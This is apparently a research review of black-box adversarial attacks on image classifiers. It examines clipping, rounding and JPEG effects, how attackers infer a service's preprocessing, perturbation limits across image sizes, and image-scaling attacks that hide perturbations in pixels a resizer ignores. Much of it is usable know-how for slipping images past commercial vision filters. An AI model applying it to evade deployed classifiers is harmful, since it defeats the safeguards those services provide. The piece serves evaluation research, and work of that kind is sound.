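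They count every query in an attack, including five random ones at the start, but put no price on knowing the input size. Their averages also cover only successful attacks, so they leave out any trial runs behind the choice of 64 by 64. The comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images came out as follows:

| Attack | Inception v3: success | Inception v3: average queries | ViT-B/16: success | ViT-B/16: average queries |
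|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 80.4% | 1,154 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 99.9% | 204 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 100% | 311 |

On ViT-B/16, a transformer network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, RIBA without the extra setting had a median of 79 queries, against 102 for Square Attack. On Inception v3, Square Attack stayed ahead on both measures in the table, even with RIBA's tuned setting.

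An attacker who didn't know the input size could alternate between RIBA's two versions and stop when either succeeded. For each image, this would take at most about twice as many queries as the better version alone, so knowing the input size would save RIBA at most about half of these queries.

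## What does an attack gain by sending pixel values no image file can hold?

An attack on the resized array can send values below 0 or above 1, and it can send fractions that fall between the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. A test that stands in for an upload has to meet three requirements, which papers often run together:

- **The final image is in range.** Every value in the finished adversarial example lies between 0 and 1.
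- **Every query is in range.** The same holds for each trial picture the attack sends along the way.
- **Every query passes through a file.** The classifier receives the values that remain after the tester saves the picture and loads it again.

An attack can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECLIPSE, an attack designed for real-world conditions. Its pseudocode clips each new version of the image to the range 0 to 1. But to measure how a pixel value affects the score, it adds 1 to that value, which puts any value above 0 out of range. If a program clipped these queries, a value of 0.9 would rise by only 0.1 and a value of 1.0 would not change.

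### How clipping affects a gradient estimate

Many attacks estimate how steeply the classifier's error rises as a pixel gets brighter. They send a pair of queries, one with the pixel brighter and one with it darker, and divide the difference in error by the distance between the two values. For a pixel value x, a step h and an error L, the estimate is

[L(x + h) − L(x − h)] / 2h.

If a pixel value is 1.0, the step is 0.1 and the error changes at a constant rate g, an attack without clipping sends 1.1 and 0.9. The two errors differ by 0.2g, and dividing by 0.2 gives g. Clipping turns 1.1 into 1.0, so the errors differ by only 0.1g, but the attack still divides by 0.2 and gets g/2.

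If a value's distance m from the end of the range is smaller than h, the estimate shrinks to g × (h + m)/(2h). With a step of 0.1, this affects levels 0 to 25 and 230 to 255. At level 240, the estimate shrinks by about a fifth. The estimates are therefore least accurate for night scenes, overexposed skies and products on white backgrounds. With a step of 0.001, only pixels at exactly 0 or 255 are affected.

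The loss for a whole picture is smaller than these figures suggest. Attacks such as Bandits change all the values at once and mainly use the direction of the estimated gradient, so halving every slope would do no harm. The direction changes only because some slopes shrink more than others. If s_i is the factor for value i, between 1/2 and 1, the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the shrunken one is

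Σ s_i g_i² / √(Σ s_i² g_i² × Σ g_i²),

where 1 means that they point the same way. This can't fall below 2√2/3, or about 0.94. An attack that sends far fewer queries than the picture has values would need at most about an eighth more queries to make up for it. For this kind of estimate, then, out-of-range queries are a small advantage.

An attacker can correct the estimate by dividing by the actual distance between the clipped values, here 0.1. But when the queries change every pixel at random, this also doubles the noise at the corrected pixels, which may make a rough estimate worse. Moving the pair inwards, to 1.0 and 0.8, avoids the problem because both values are valid and still 0.2 apart, though they measure the slope around 0.9.

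*Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks* (Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer, 2018) uses a similar shift for the adversarial example itself. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, a white pixel may end up anywhere from 0.95 to 1.0, so the attack starts it at 0.975 and searches 0.025 to either side. The attack is white-box, but a black-box attack could search the same intervals, which would keep all its queries in range.

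SimBA and Square Attack compare the scores of particular pictures rather than estimating slopes, and a clipped query gives the score of a picture that the attacker could use. Clipping makes SimBA waste a query when it tries to brighten a white pixel, but it doesn't distort the score.

### Does Bandits send out-of-range values?

Wu and colleagues describe the fault in Bandits differently in two versions of their paper. In the July 2024 version, they object that the attack may leave the valid range while it estimates gradients. In the 2025 version, they write that it "does not clip the pixel value of adversarial images". If only the queries leave the range, every reported success is still a valid image, but the attack had slightly better information for finding it. If the finished images leave the range, some of the successes may be images that nobody could upload.

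Both objections are right on a literal reading, because the pseudocode by Ilyas and colleagues has no clipping step. The projection step in their general method limits only the distance from the original, although they say it keeps the altered image "always a valid perturbation". A white pixel could rise from 1 to 1.05 and stay within an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

The official code, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry), may clip pixel values even if the pseudocode doesn't. Its README gives the commands that reproduce the published results but doesn't mention clipping. Neither the paper nor the README makes clear whether the published success rates include out-of-range images.

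A tester can check whether an attack's success depends on invalid pixel values by clipping each finished image to the valid range and classifying it again, which takes one extra query per image. Clipping can't push an image past the perturbation limit, because the original pixels are in range and clipping only moves out-of-range values closer to them.

Clipping the queries could cost Bandits more than the eighth calculated above. Its two queries are

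x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu),

where v is the running estimate of the gradient, u is a random direction, and ε and δ set the sizes of the changes. Suppose v already pushes a white pixel upwards by more than the random part does. Both queries then go above 1, clipping makes both of them 1.0, and the pair gives no information about that pixel. The lower bound of 0.94 assumes that at least half the slope gets through, so it doesn't cover this case.

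### Changes too small to save

The pixel levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, and saving rounds each value to the nearest level. If a pixel starts at a stored level, saving erases any change smaller than 1/510, or about 0.00196. When every change in a pair of queries is that small, both files are copies of the original. The classifier then returns the same scores for both, and the attacker has used two queries to measure a slope of zero.

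Ilyas and colleagues point out that a smaller step makes the slope more accurate but also less reliable, because of limited precision and noise. They chose their settings by trying many combinations. If those trials used decimal arrays, as ordinary research code does, nothing would have ruled out steps that an image file can't hold.

For Bandits they list a probe size, ε, of 0.1 for L-infinity attacks and 0.01 for L2 attacks. These numbers look much larger than 0.00196, but they aren't changes per pixel, because the attack spreads each probe over the whole picture. In one equation, the researchers scale the direction to a length of 1, and in the pseudocode they don't. On Inception v3, with tiles 6 pixels wide, the two readings give these typical changes for the first pair of queries:

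| Attack setting | Probe size ε | Change per value, direction scaled to length 1 | Change per value, pseudocode taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.00019 | 0.0012 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

All four are below 0.00196. In three cases, the first two queries would save as exact copies of the original. In the fourth, about 9% of the tile values would each change by one full level, because random changes vary in size.

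Later queries start from an altered image, which may contain values between pixel levels if the attacker doesn't round it. A probe of 0.0002 in each direction would then push about one value in ten across a rounding boundary. Each of those values would change by a full level, ten times the intended difference, and the rest would stay the same. The resulting estimate would still carry some information, but it would be much noisier.

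By this arithmetic, fractional pixel values matter more to Bandits than out-of-range values do, although Wu and colleagues single it out for its out-of-range values. Larger or more concentrated probes would fix this. A probe of length 0.1 could shift 18 of the 7,500 tile values by one full level and leave the rest unchanged. A tester who adds file saving but keeps the published probe size is partly measuring the effect of a bad setting. The same calculation isn't possible for NES, the older gradient-estimating attack that Ilyas and colleagues compare with Bandits, because the settings they list for it don't include a probe size.

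The two versions of SimBA react to rounding in opposite ways. At the inventors' step size of 0.2, the pixel version changes one value by 51 levels, and rounding hardly matters. The cosine version spreads a change of the same L2 length over a whole colour channel. On a 224-by-224 picture, no value then changes by more than

0.2 × 2/224 ≈ 0.0018,

which is just under the threshold. If the tester saves every query as a file, each one comes out identical to the original. The score never falls, SimBA drops every direction it tries, and the image never changes. On a larger picture, the waves are fainter still. A step size of 1 would survive, with a peak change of about two levels, but then only 25 steps are certain to stay within an L2 limit of 5, down from 625.

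Square Attack makes large changes, so rounding affects it only through the perturbation limit. A limit of 0.05 equals 12.75 levels. Rounding to 13 breaks the limit, and rounding to 12 gives up 6% of the allowed change. Addad and colleagues avoided this by setting their limits at 4, 8 and 16 levels. They also saved the finished images as PNG files and reloaded them before counting successes. With a limit of 4 levels, their targeted attack still succeeded on 97.6% of the images against a version of Inception v3 trained to resist attacks. Rounding a finished image therefore doesn't necessarily make the attack fail, at least when a white-box attacker has pushed the image well into the wrong class.

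HopSkipJump's final images are more vulnerable to rounding because they lie close to the boundary where the label flips. Their median L2 distance after 20,000 queries is 0.84, which averages about half a level per value on a 224-by-224 picture. Saving such an image could restore the correct label.

Rounding limits the file to whole-number pixel values, but a resizer that averages pixels can still pass fractions to the network. An attacker with a full-resolution photograph can therefore change the model's input in smaller steps than one who uploads a picture of exactly 224 by 224 pixels.

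### What JPEG discards

JPEG compression removes more than rounding pixel values does. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel, 2018) describes how the encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a mixture of 64 cosine patterns, from a uniform shade to fine checks. The encoder then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. If that number is 20, strengths of 24 and 28 both become 20. The rounding is coarser for finer patterns, which people notice less. Only this rounding and the conversion of colours lose information.

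The shape of a change largely determines whether it survives rounding. Changing one pixel by 12 levels affects all 64 patterns, with a typical strength of 12/8 = 1.5 in each, which rounding can easily remove. If every pixel in the block changes by 12 levels, only the uniform pattern changes, by 8 × 12 = 96.

Aydemir and colleagues measured the effect of JPEG compression on white-box attacks against Inception v3. A multi-step attack with a limit of 15 levels cut the network's accuracy to 1.6%. The lightest compression they tried raised it only to 3.1%, while stronger compression raised it to 45.2%. The strongest of their four fixed quality levels lowered it again to 39.3%, because compression also damages the picture. Accuracy depends so heavily on compression strength that describing a test only as "JPEG" is inadequate.

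Panebianco and colleagues tested black-box attacks by altering pictures of cats until the network ResNet152V2 classified them as dogs, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. They then compressed the finished images and counted an image as surviving if the network's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

| Attack | Median loss of confidence | Lost less than 0.3 | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 89.33% | 18.67% |
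| Square Attack | 0.50 | 26.67% | 15.33% |
| SimBA, pixel version | 0.50 | 4.00% | 2.00% |
| SimBA, cosine version | 0.50 | 4.67% | 1.33% |

Panebianco and colleagues suggest that ECLIPSE and Square Attack did better because their changes are coarser. In their test of ECLIPSE's parts, removing the step that blurs the estimated gradient cut survival from 18.67% to 0.67%, which supports this explanation. The cosine version of SimBA complicates it, because that attack also uses mostly coarse patterns and still did badly. Its many faint waves may add up to too little in any one block to survive the rounding.

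In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues call the 89% ECLIPSE's rate of adversarial success after compression, but it is only the share of images for which the network's confidence in the wrong class fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5. An image that then loses 0.2 still counts toward the 89%, even though confidence in "dog" could be little more than 0.3. The network could then classify the image as "cat" again.

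The experiment also compresses each picture only once, after the attack has finished. If every query went through JPEG, SimBA and Square Attack would keep only the changes that still helped after compression. More of their finished images should then still fool the model after compression, though finding them would probably take more queries. Some attackers go further and learn the compression settings. The paper gives no JPEG quality setting, so readers can't use its percentages to predict the loss on a particular service.

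Sending a PNG file avoids this loss only if the service accepts PNG and doesn't apply lossy compression before classifying the picture. Wu and colleagues say that Google Cloud Vision and Imagga accept JPEG images, but don't say whether they accept other formats. A test that applies JPEG compression to every query is realistic only for a service that accepts only JPEG or recompresses the images it receives. Saving an image as an ordinary PNG file still clips its pixel values and rounds them to 8 bits.

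## Is the model's preprocessing really hidden from an attacker?

When Wu and colleagues call published tests unfair, they assume that an attacker doesn't know the model's input size. The 2025 version of their paper extends this criticism to three papers from 2024 and 2025. But an attacker may be able to look up the input size and resizing method, guess them, or work them out from the service's answers. If that takes little effort, a test that gives the attacker this information is only slightly unrealistic.

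### Looking it up or guessing it

The preprocessing of a public model is rarely secret. The company Hugging Face hosts thousands of models, and according to its *Image processors*, each pretrained model has a configuration file that records the image size and other settings. One such file specifies resizing the shorter side to 224 pixels and cropping to the central 224 by 224. It gives the resizing method as code 2, which means bilinear in the image library Pillow. A service that runs a public model unchanged probably uses the published settings.

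Without such a file, an attacker can still guess the preprocessing, because most models use one of a few input sizes. Sitawarin and colleagues list seven typical ones (224, 248, 256, 288, 299, 384 and 512 pixels), each with bilinear or bicubic resizing, for 14 combinations. A company that trained its own network may have chosen something else. Even with the right size, the attacker may get the resizer wrong, since image libraries implement "bilinear" resizing differently.

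### What does one preprocessor cost an attack?

*Preprocessors Matter!* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, ICML 2023) measures how much knowing the preprocessor helps an attacker. The researchers put a preprocessor in front of ResNet-18, a network with a 224-pixel input, and compared attacks that ignored it with versions adapted to it. They used 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and 5,000 queries for each.

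All four attacks use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts with a picture the classifier gets wrong and moves it along the boundary between labels towards the original. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which that boundary is closest. The other two are HopSkipJump and QEBA, a related attack that searches a smaller space. The main measure is the average L2 distance between the original and the altered picture at full size, so a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

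Each cell below lists the distance for the unaware attack, then the distance for the aware attack. QEBA's distances are larger because its attacks were targeted.

| Preprocessing | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | QEBA (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 19.1 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 6.5 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 3.6 | 22.2 / 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1,024 to 224 | 21.2 / 4.7 | 24.8 / 5.8 | 16.5 / 3.7 | 90.5 / 19.4 |
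| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 32.7 / 7.4 | 38.2 / 9.1 | 25.5 / 6.0 | 90.3 / 30.0 |
| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 25.7 / 5.8 | 29.2 / 7.1 | 20.6 / 4.5 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| 8-bit rounding | – | – | 5.0 / 3.9 | 26.5 / 20.6 |
| 4-bit rounding | – | – | 9.7 / 3.1 | 56.4 / 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | – | – | 9.2 / 1.5 | 52.7 / 21.0 |

Sitawarin and colleagues claim in their abstract that a single preprocessor makes attacks "up to seven× less effective". The table supports this for bilinear resizing, which raises HopSkipJump's distance from 3.6 to 25.5. The factor of seven refers to the size of the change the attack must make to the picture, not to its success rate or number of queries.

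The example in their introduction is weaker. They compare a distance of 3.7 with one of 28.5, but the 28.5 comes from HopSkipJump at its default settings, with nearest-neighbour resizing. Tuning reduced it to 16.5, which is 4.6 times the distance without preprocessing.

Smaller pictures also reduce the loss. With nearest-neighbour resizing, HopSkipJump's L2 distance was 16.5 for a 1,024-pixel picture, 8.1 for a 512-pixel one and 3.9 for a 256-pixel one. The 512-pixel figure is the best guide to typical ImageNet photographs. The distance grows with picture size partly because a larger picture has more values that count towards it. Comparing aware and unaware attacks on pictures of the same size avoids this problem. For the 1,024-pixel pictures in the table, the aware attacks cut the distance by a factor of 3 to 4.7.

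Other networks gave similar results. When the attacker knew the preprocessor, the distance for targeted QEBA fell from 134.2 to 32.3 on EfficientNetV2-Tiny with nearest-neighbour resizing, and from 95.9 to 48.1 on DeiT3-Small with JPEG compression.

These figures don't apply directly to SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, the attacks in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Those attacks are score-based, meaning they use the model's output probabilities, so they can learn from a change too weak to flip a label. *Preprocessors Matter!* supports the general claim that tests on networks without preprocessing overstate how well attacks work, but it doesn't measure the size of this effect for score-based attacks.

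### Why do unaware attacks fall behind?

If preprocessing removes the differences between an attack's trial images, the network receives the same array each time, and the attacker uses several queries to get the same answer. The final image also contains changes that don't affect the label but still increase its distance from the original.

For cropping, we can estimate how much these useless changes increase an attack's distance. If an attack spreads its change evenly over a 256×256 picture and the service crops the picture to 224×224, the whole change is 256/224, or about 1.14, times as long as the part that reaches the network. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the distances were 8–16% larger for unaware attacks than for aware ones, close to the predicted 14%.

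The same calculation works for nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, which reads about one pixel in 21. It predicts that the distance will grow by a factor of 1,024/224, or 4.57, taking HopSkipJump from 3.6 to 16.5, which matches the measured distance. For this resizer, changes to pixels it ignores account for the whole loss, and uninformative queries add nothing further.

More queries don't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with 500 to 50,000 queries per image and found that its distance levelled off after about 10,000. The version unaware of the preprocessing never reached a distance as low as that of the aware version.

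If the service crops or resizes images, an attacker who knows the preprocessing can shrink the picture first and run an ordinary attack on the small version, which the service passes to the network unchanged. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the full-size photograph that shrinks to the same result. This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, so in those cases the attacker works at full size and favours changes that survive the preprocessing.

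Sitawarin and colleagues write that their preprocessing-aware attacks "recover the same efficacy as when attacking the model alone". This is true of cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but with bilinear resizing HopSkipJump reached only 6.0, against 3.6 for the model alone. Bilinear resizing averages several pixels, so even an attacker who knows exactly how the preprocessing works has to change all of them to get the full effect. A tester who builds knowledge of the preprocessing into an attack should therefore still run the attack's images through that preprocessing.

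JPEG compression at quality 60 had the opposite effect. The preprocessing-aware version of HopSkipJump needed a distance of 1.5, less than half of what it needed on the network without preprocessing, perhaps because compression alone had already moved some images towards a wrong label.

An attack that uses knowledge of the preprocessing can still do worse than one that ignores it. Sitawarin and colleagues state that attacking the shrunken picture is always better than ignoring the resizer, but their full results include exceptions. For 256-pixel pictures with bilinear resizing, attacking the shrunken picture gave HopSkipJump a larger distance than the unaware attack, 6.1 against 5.1. This method minimizes the change to the small picture, which isn't quite the same as minimizing the change to the original. Their other aware method, which works at full size, reached 3.4.

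Real services combine several preprocessing steps, and knowing the steps helped less in tests that did the same. Sitawarin and colleagues resized 1,024-pixel pictures to 256, cropped them to 224 and rounded them to 8 bits, much as an ordinary ResNet service might. Knowing all three steps cut targeted QEBA's distance by 20%, from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG compression at quality 60 in place of the rounding, knowing the steps cut the distance from 283.1 to 153.7. Both reduced distances are still at least five times the 19.1 that QEBA achieved on the network without preprocessing, so the attacker still lacked most of the advantage of a test at the model input.

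### Can an attacker identify the preprocessing?

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can identify the preprocessing by guessing and checking. The attacker picks a candidate from a list and alters a picture in ways that this candidate would erase. The model's label stays the same if the guess is right and probably changes if it's wrong. The attacker repeats the check until a wrong candidate would have at most a 1% chance of passing. The method needs only labels and ordinary 8-bit image files.

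They tried it on models hosted by Hugging Face, choosing 10 ImageNet models at random for each experiment:

| What the attacker had to find | Average queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |
| Resizing, typical sizes only | 48.7 | 6.8 |
| Central crop, any size | 52.0 | 1.3 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 | 22.8 |

"Typical" here means that at least two models used the same settings. Preparing the test pictures takes about 40 queries, so checking a short list adds little. The long list takes more queries, and the number is less predictable. The standard deviation is 543, so some models probably needed more than 1,000 queries, although Sitawarin and colleagues describe the number as "only a few hundred".

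Sitawarin and colleagues report no failure rate, but their method can't identify a resizer that isn't on its list, such as an unusual anti-aliased version. It also assumes that applying the preprocessing twice gives the same result as applying it once. This is true of rounding but not of a resize to 256 pixels followed by a crop to 224, because a second pass would enlarge the cropped picture and crop it again. They propose identifying such steps one at a time. A service that varied its preprocessing at random would be even harder to identify, since the label could change even when the guess was right.

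A long list also makes false matches more likely. If each wrong candidate has a 1% chance of passing, a list with 600 wrong candidates could produce about six false matches. A stricter threshold would prevent most of them but require more queries. Sitawarin and colleagues don't measure how much worse an attack performs if the attacker relies on a wrong match.

The choice of targets also limits the result. The researchers used Hugging Face because it publishes most models' settings, which let them check their answers. They therefore showed only that an attacker can identify preprocessing that was already public. They didn't test a proprietary service, where the list of candidates may be incomplete and nobody outside the company can confirm a match.

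Work on newer systems also treats preprocessing as private. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They infer part of the preprocessing of GPT and Claude models from the models' answers, using about 48,000 queries in a full run. They would class a system with no single fixed input size as "non-identifiable".

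### Who pays for the knowledge?

Suppose that identifying the preprocessing takes 300 queries. For an attacker with one picture and a budget of 1,000 queries, that is 30% of the budget. For an attacker with 1,000 pictures, it comes to 0.3 queries per picture, because the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once. In general, C queries spread over n pictures add C/n to the cost of each:

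| Identification cost | Share of a 1,000-query budget, one picture | Added queries per picture, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 49 queries (typical sizes) | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 300 queries | 30% | 0.3 |
| 632 queries (any size) | 63% | 0.63 |

At the price Wu and colleagues give, about $1 per 1,000 requests, 300 queries cost only 30 cents. These figures support tests that assume the attacker knows the preprocessing, as long as the attacker has many pictures and the service doesn't change its preprocessing partway through. They support such tests much less when the attacker wants to get one particular photograph past a filter.

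Sitawarin and colleagues say on their conference poster that identifying one preprocessor usually takes fewer queries than finding one adversarial example. That is plausible for decision-based attacks, which used 5,000 queries per picture in their tests. Score-based attacks can need far fewer. Square Attack averaged 73 queries in Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, so a 632-query search for the preprocessor would take as many queries as attacking almost nine pictures.

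An attacker may need more queries to tune the attack than to identify the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues tried about five settings for most attacks and reported the best, without counting the queries used in the other trials. Trying four extra settings on a single picture, at 5,000 queries each, would take 20,000 queries, more than 30 times as many as the 632-query search. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to use queries for tuning.

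Knowledge of the model's preprocessing, even if easy to obtain, can decide a comparison when only one attack has it. For large images, where resizing removes more, this knowledge mattered more than the choice of attack. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels, Sign-OPT reached a distance of 5.8 with the knowledge, while HopSkipJump, normally the stronger attack, reached 16.5 without it. In Sitawarin and colleagues' cropping results, however, HopSkipJump reached 4.2 without the knowledge and Sign-OPT only 5.8 with it, which contradicts their claim that even their least efficient preprocessing-aware attack beats every unaware one.

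Giving every attack knowledge of the model's preprocessing can also change their ranking. At default settings and with the same resizer, Sign-OPT ranked first when the attacks had no knowledge of the resizer, with a distance of 24.8, against 28.5 for HopSkipJump and 45.4 for the Boundary Attack. When all three had that knowledge, HopSkipJump ranked first with 3.8, followed by Sign-OPT with 5.8 and the Boundary Attack with 9.8. After tuning, HopSkipJump ranked first in both cases.

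Wu and colleagues are right that knowing the model's preprocessing is an advantage, though their critics can fairly reply that an attacker may be able to identify it with few queries. A comparison can either count the queries used to identify the preprocessing or give every attack that knowledge. If it counts them, it has to include them even when identification fails, and the tester has to state how many pictures they are spread across. If it gives the knowledge away, every attack should receive the same details and still have to send full-size files.

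Attacks may then differ in how well they use knowledge of the preprocessing, which is a legitimate reason for one to win. Sitawarin and colleagues compared their method, which attacks the shrunken picture, with one from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that also takes account of the resizer. In a targeted test with nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels, the older method cut HopSkipJump's distance from 153.4 to 112.6, while Sitawarin's cut it to 33.3.

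## Does the same perturbation limit mean the same thing at every image size?

The same perturbation limit can give an attack different amounts of freedom on a full-size photograph and on the resized array. Changing every pixel by the same small amount produces a larger L2 norm on a larger image, but the same L-infinity norm.

The root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the typical change to one value, puts pictures of different sizes on the same scale. For a picture with d values,

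RMS change = L2 length / √d,

and an L-infinity limit of ε allows an L2 length of up to ε√d. The table applies both formulas to the limits that Andriushchenko and colleagues set for ImageNet. It gives the RMS change in grey levels, the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

| Picture | Values | RMS change allowed by an L2 limit of 5 | L2 length allowed by an L-infinity limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
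| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 3.3 levels | 19.4 |
| 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 2.5 levels | 25.9 |
| 896 by 896 | 2,408,448 | 0.8 levels | 77.6 |
| 12-megapixel photograph | 36,000,000 | 0.2 levels | 300 |

On the 896-pixel photograph, an L2 limit of 5 is too tight to change every value by one level. An attacker who has to save an ordinary image file could change about two-thirds of the values by one level each. On the 12-megapixel photograph, that share drops below 5%. The L2 limit on the 896-pixel photograph would have to be 20 to allow the same change of 3.3 levels per value as on the small array.

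The mismatch also affects tests at the model input, because networks differ in input size. An L2 limit of 5 allows a quarter less change per value on Inception v3, which takes 299-pixel inputs, than on a network that takes 224-pixel inputs. A lower success rate on Inception v3 may therefore partly reflect a tighter limit per value.

### When does full resolution help the attacker?

Suppose a service shrinks the 896-pixel photograph to 224 pixels, and an attacker who knows the resizer wants to produce a particular change in the model input. If the resizer uses only 1 pixel in 16, the attacker changes only those pixels. The change has the same L2 length in the photograph as in the model input, but the RMS change is a quarter as large because the photograph has 16 times as many values. If the resizer averages each block of 16 pixels, the attacker has to change every pixel by the full amount.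 The L2 length is then four times as large as in the model input, and the RMS change is the same.

The same reasoning covers other resizers. To change one resized pixel by c, the attacker needs changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on that satisfy w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … = c, where the w's are the resizer's weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest such change has an L2 length of

|c| / √(w₁² + w₂² + …),

which the attacker achieves by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. The denominator is the share of independent random noise that survives the resizer. A resizer that lets more noise through also makes a deliberate change cheaper.

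The table gives the smallest change to the file that produces a uniform change in the model input when the image is shrunk by a factor of 4. Each value is a multiple of the change in the model input. In the last column, the attacker minimizes the largest change to any pixel value instead of the L2 length.

| Resizer | L2 length | RMS change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
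| Bicubic, fixed window | 1.4–1.6 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of the block | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Bicubic resizing gives some pixels negative weights, so darkening them brightens the resized pixel. The attacker can therefore make the same change to the resized image with a smaller maximum change per pixel at full resolution. With the other resizers, full resolution neither helps nor hurts an attacker with an L-infinity limit.

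Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments roughly confirm the L2 column. The formula predicts that plain bilinear resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, the sizes they used, raises the distance by a factor of about 1.57. HopSkipJump needed a distance of 3.6 on the network alone, so the predicted distance with resizing is 5.7. Their preprocessing-aware version of the attack reached 6.0.

The choice of measure can therefore decide which attack wins. Suppose attack A works at the model input and needs a perturbation with an L2 length of 4, while attack B works on the 896-pixel photograph with nearest-neighbour resizing and needs a length of 5. Attack A wins on L2 length, but B wins on RMS change, at 0.8 levels against 2.6 for A, even though B changes the network's input more.

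### Attacking the resizer and the model together

Image-scaling attacks exploit the pixels that a resizer ignores. As Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe it, the attacker has a source picture S and a different, small target picture T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes S shrink to T:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖_∞ ≤ ε.

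The change is too large to count as a small perturbation in the usual sense. If the shrunken source and the target differ by 0.3 per value, the change has an L2 length of about 116 even with nearest-neighbour resizing, which is more than 20 times the usual limit.

In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Yue Gao, Ilia Shumailov and Kassem Fawaz use the ignored pixels to hide an adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture. They adapt two attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Random noise drawn at full size falls mostly on ignored pixels, so they draw the noise u at the model's input size and then map it back to the full-size picture.

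Finding the full-size noise that shrinks exactly to u requires solving an optimization problem for every sample, so the attack takes a single gradient step towards it instead. When the resizer is a matrix G, that step is proportional to Gᵀu, so each pixel gets noise in proportion to its weight. In a test on 50 images, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 1.72 with this shortcut, close to the 1.68 it reached with the exact method, which used 1,000 optimization steps per sample.

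The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels, a ResNet-50 with a 224-pixel input, and OpenCV's linear resizer. This setup favours the attacker because the resizer reads only one pixel in nine when it shrinks an image by a factor of exactly 3. At a factor of 4, hiding a perturbation would take twice the L2 length needed at a factor of 3.

Gao and colleagues divide each L2 distance by the shrink factor "to compare perturbation across different resolutions". The result is the RMS change in different units. The table gives their median distances after 10,000 queries and the plain L2 distances, recovered by multiplying by 3.

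| What the attack faced | HopSkipJump: reported | HopSkipJump: plain L2 | Sign-OPT: reported | Sign-OPT: plain L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, 224-pixel picture | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Resizer and network, ordinary noise | 1.42 | 4.26 | 1.58 | 4.74 |
| Resizer and network, noise fitted to the resizer | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| The same with a median filter, adapted attack | 1.24 | 3.72 | 1.44 | 4.32 |

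Fitting the noise to the resizer cut HopSkipJump's distance by a factor of about 3.2. Both versions attacked 672-pixel images, so the reduction is the same in either measure.

The advantage of attacking a full-size file rather than the model input depends mostly on the distance measure. The reported distance falls from 1.78 to 0.45, a factor of four, but the plain L2 distance falls by only a quarter, and by less than 5% for Sign-OPT. In plain L2, an attacker who uses ordinary noise does much worse on the full-size file than at the model input.

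A second experiment varied the image size. The network classified photographs of faces by whether the person's mouth was slightly open, and HopSkipJump was again allowed 10,000 queries.

| Picture size | Reported distance | Plain L2 | Success within a reported distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (network alone) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10.8% |
| 672 | 1.73 | 5.19 | 59.6% |
| 1,120 | 1.03 | 5.15 | 90.4% |

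The plain L2 distance hardly changes with picture size. Success rises from 10.8% to 90.4% because a reported distance of 2 allows a plain L2 distance of 2, 6 or 10, depending on the picture size. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get better results by choosing a larger picture, if the service accepts it. That holds when the change is measured by RMS, because the attacker adds pixels that the resizer never reads, which lowers the average without reducing the change to the pixels it does read.

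They also attacked an image-labelling service from Tencent, using only its decisions and 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18 per image. Within a reported distance of 2, the full-size attack succeeded on 51.7% of the images and the ordinary one on 21.8%. They report using 100 images, but neither percentage is possible with exactly 100. The percentages would fit 30 out of 58 and 12 out of 55, so the two rates may cover different sets of images.

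### Which scaling defences held?

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) proposed filtering the picture before resizing it, and claimed that this prevents every variant of the image-scaling attack. One filter replaces each pixel the resizer relies on with the median of its neighbours, and the other uses a randomly chosen neighbour instead. Gao and colleagues tested both filters, along with three detectors that look for traces of a hidden picture.

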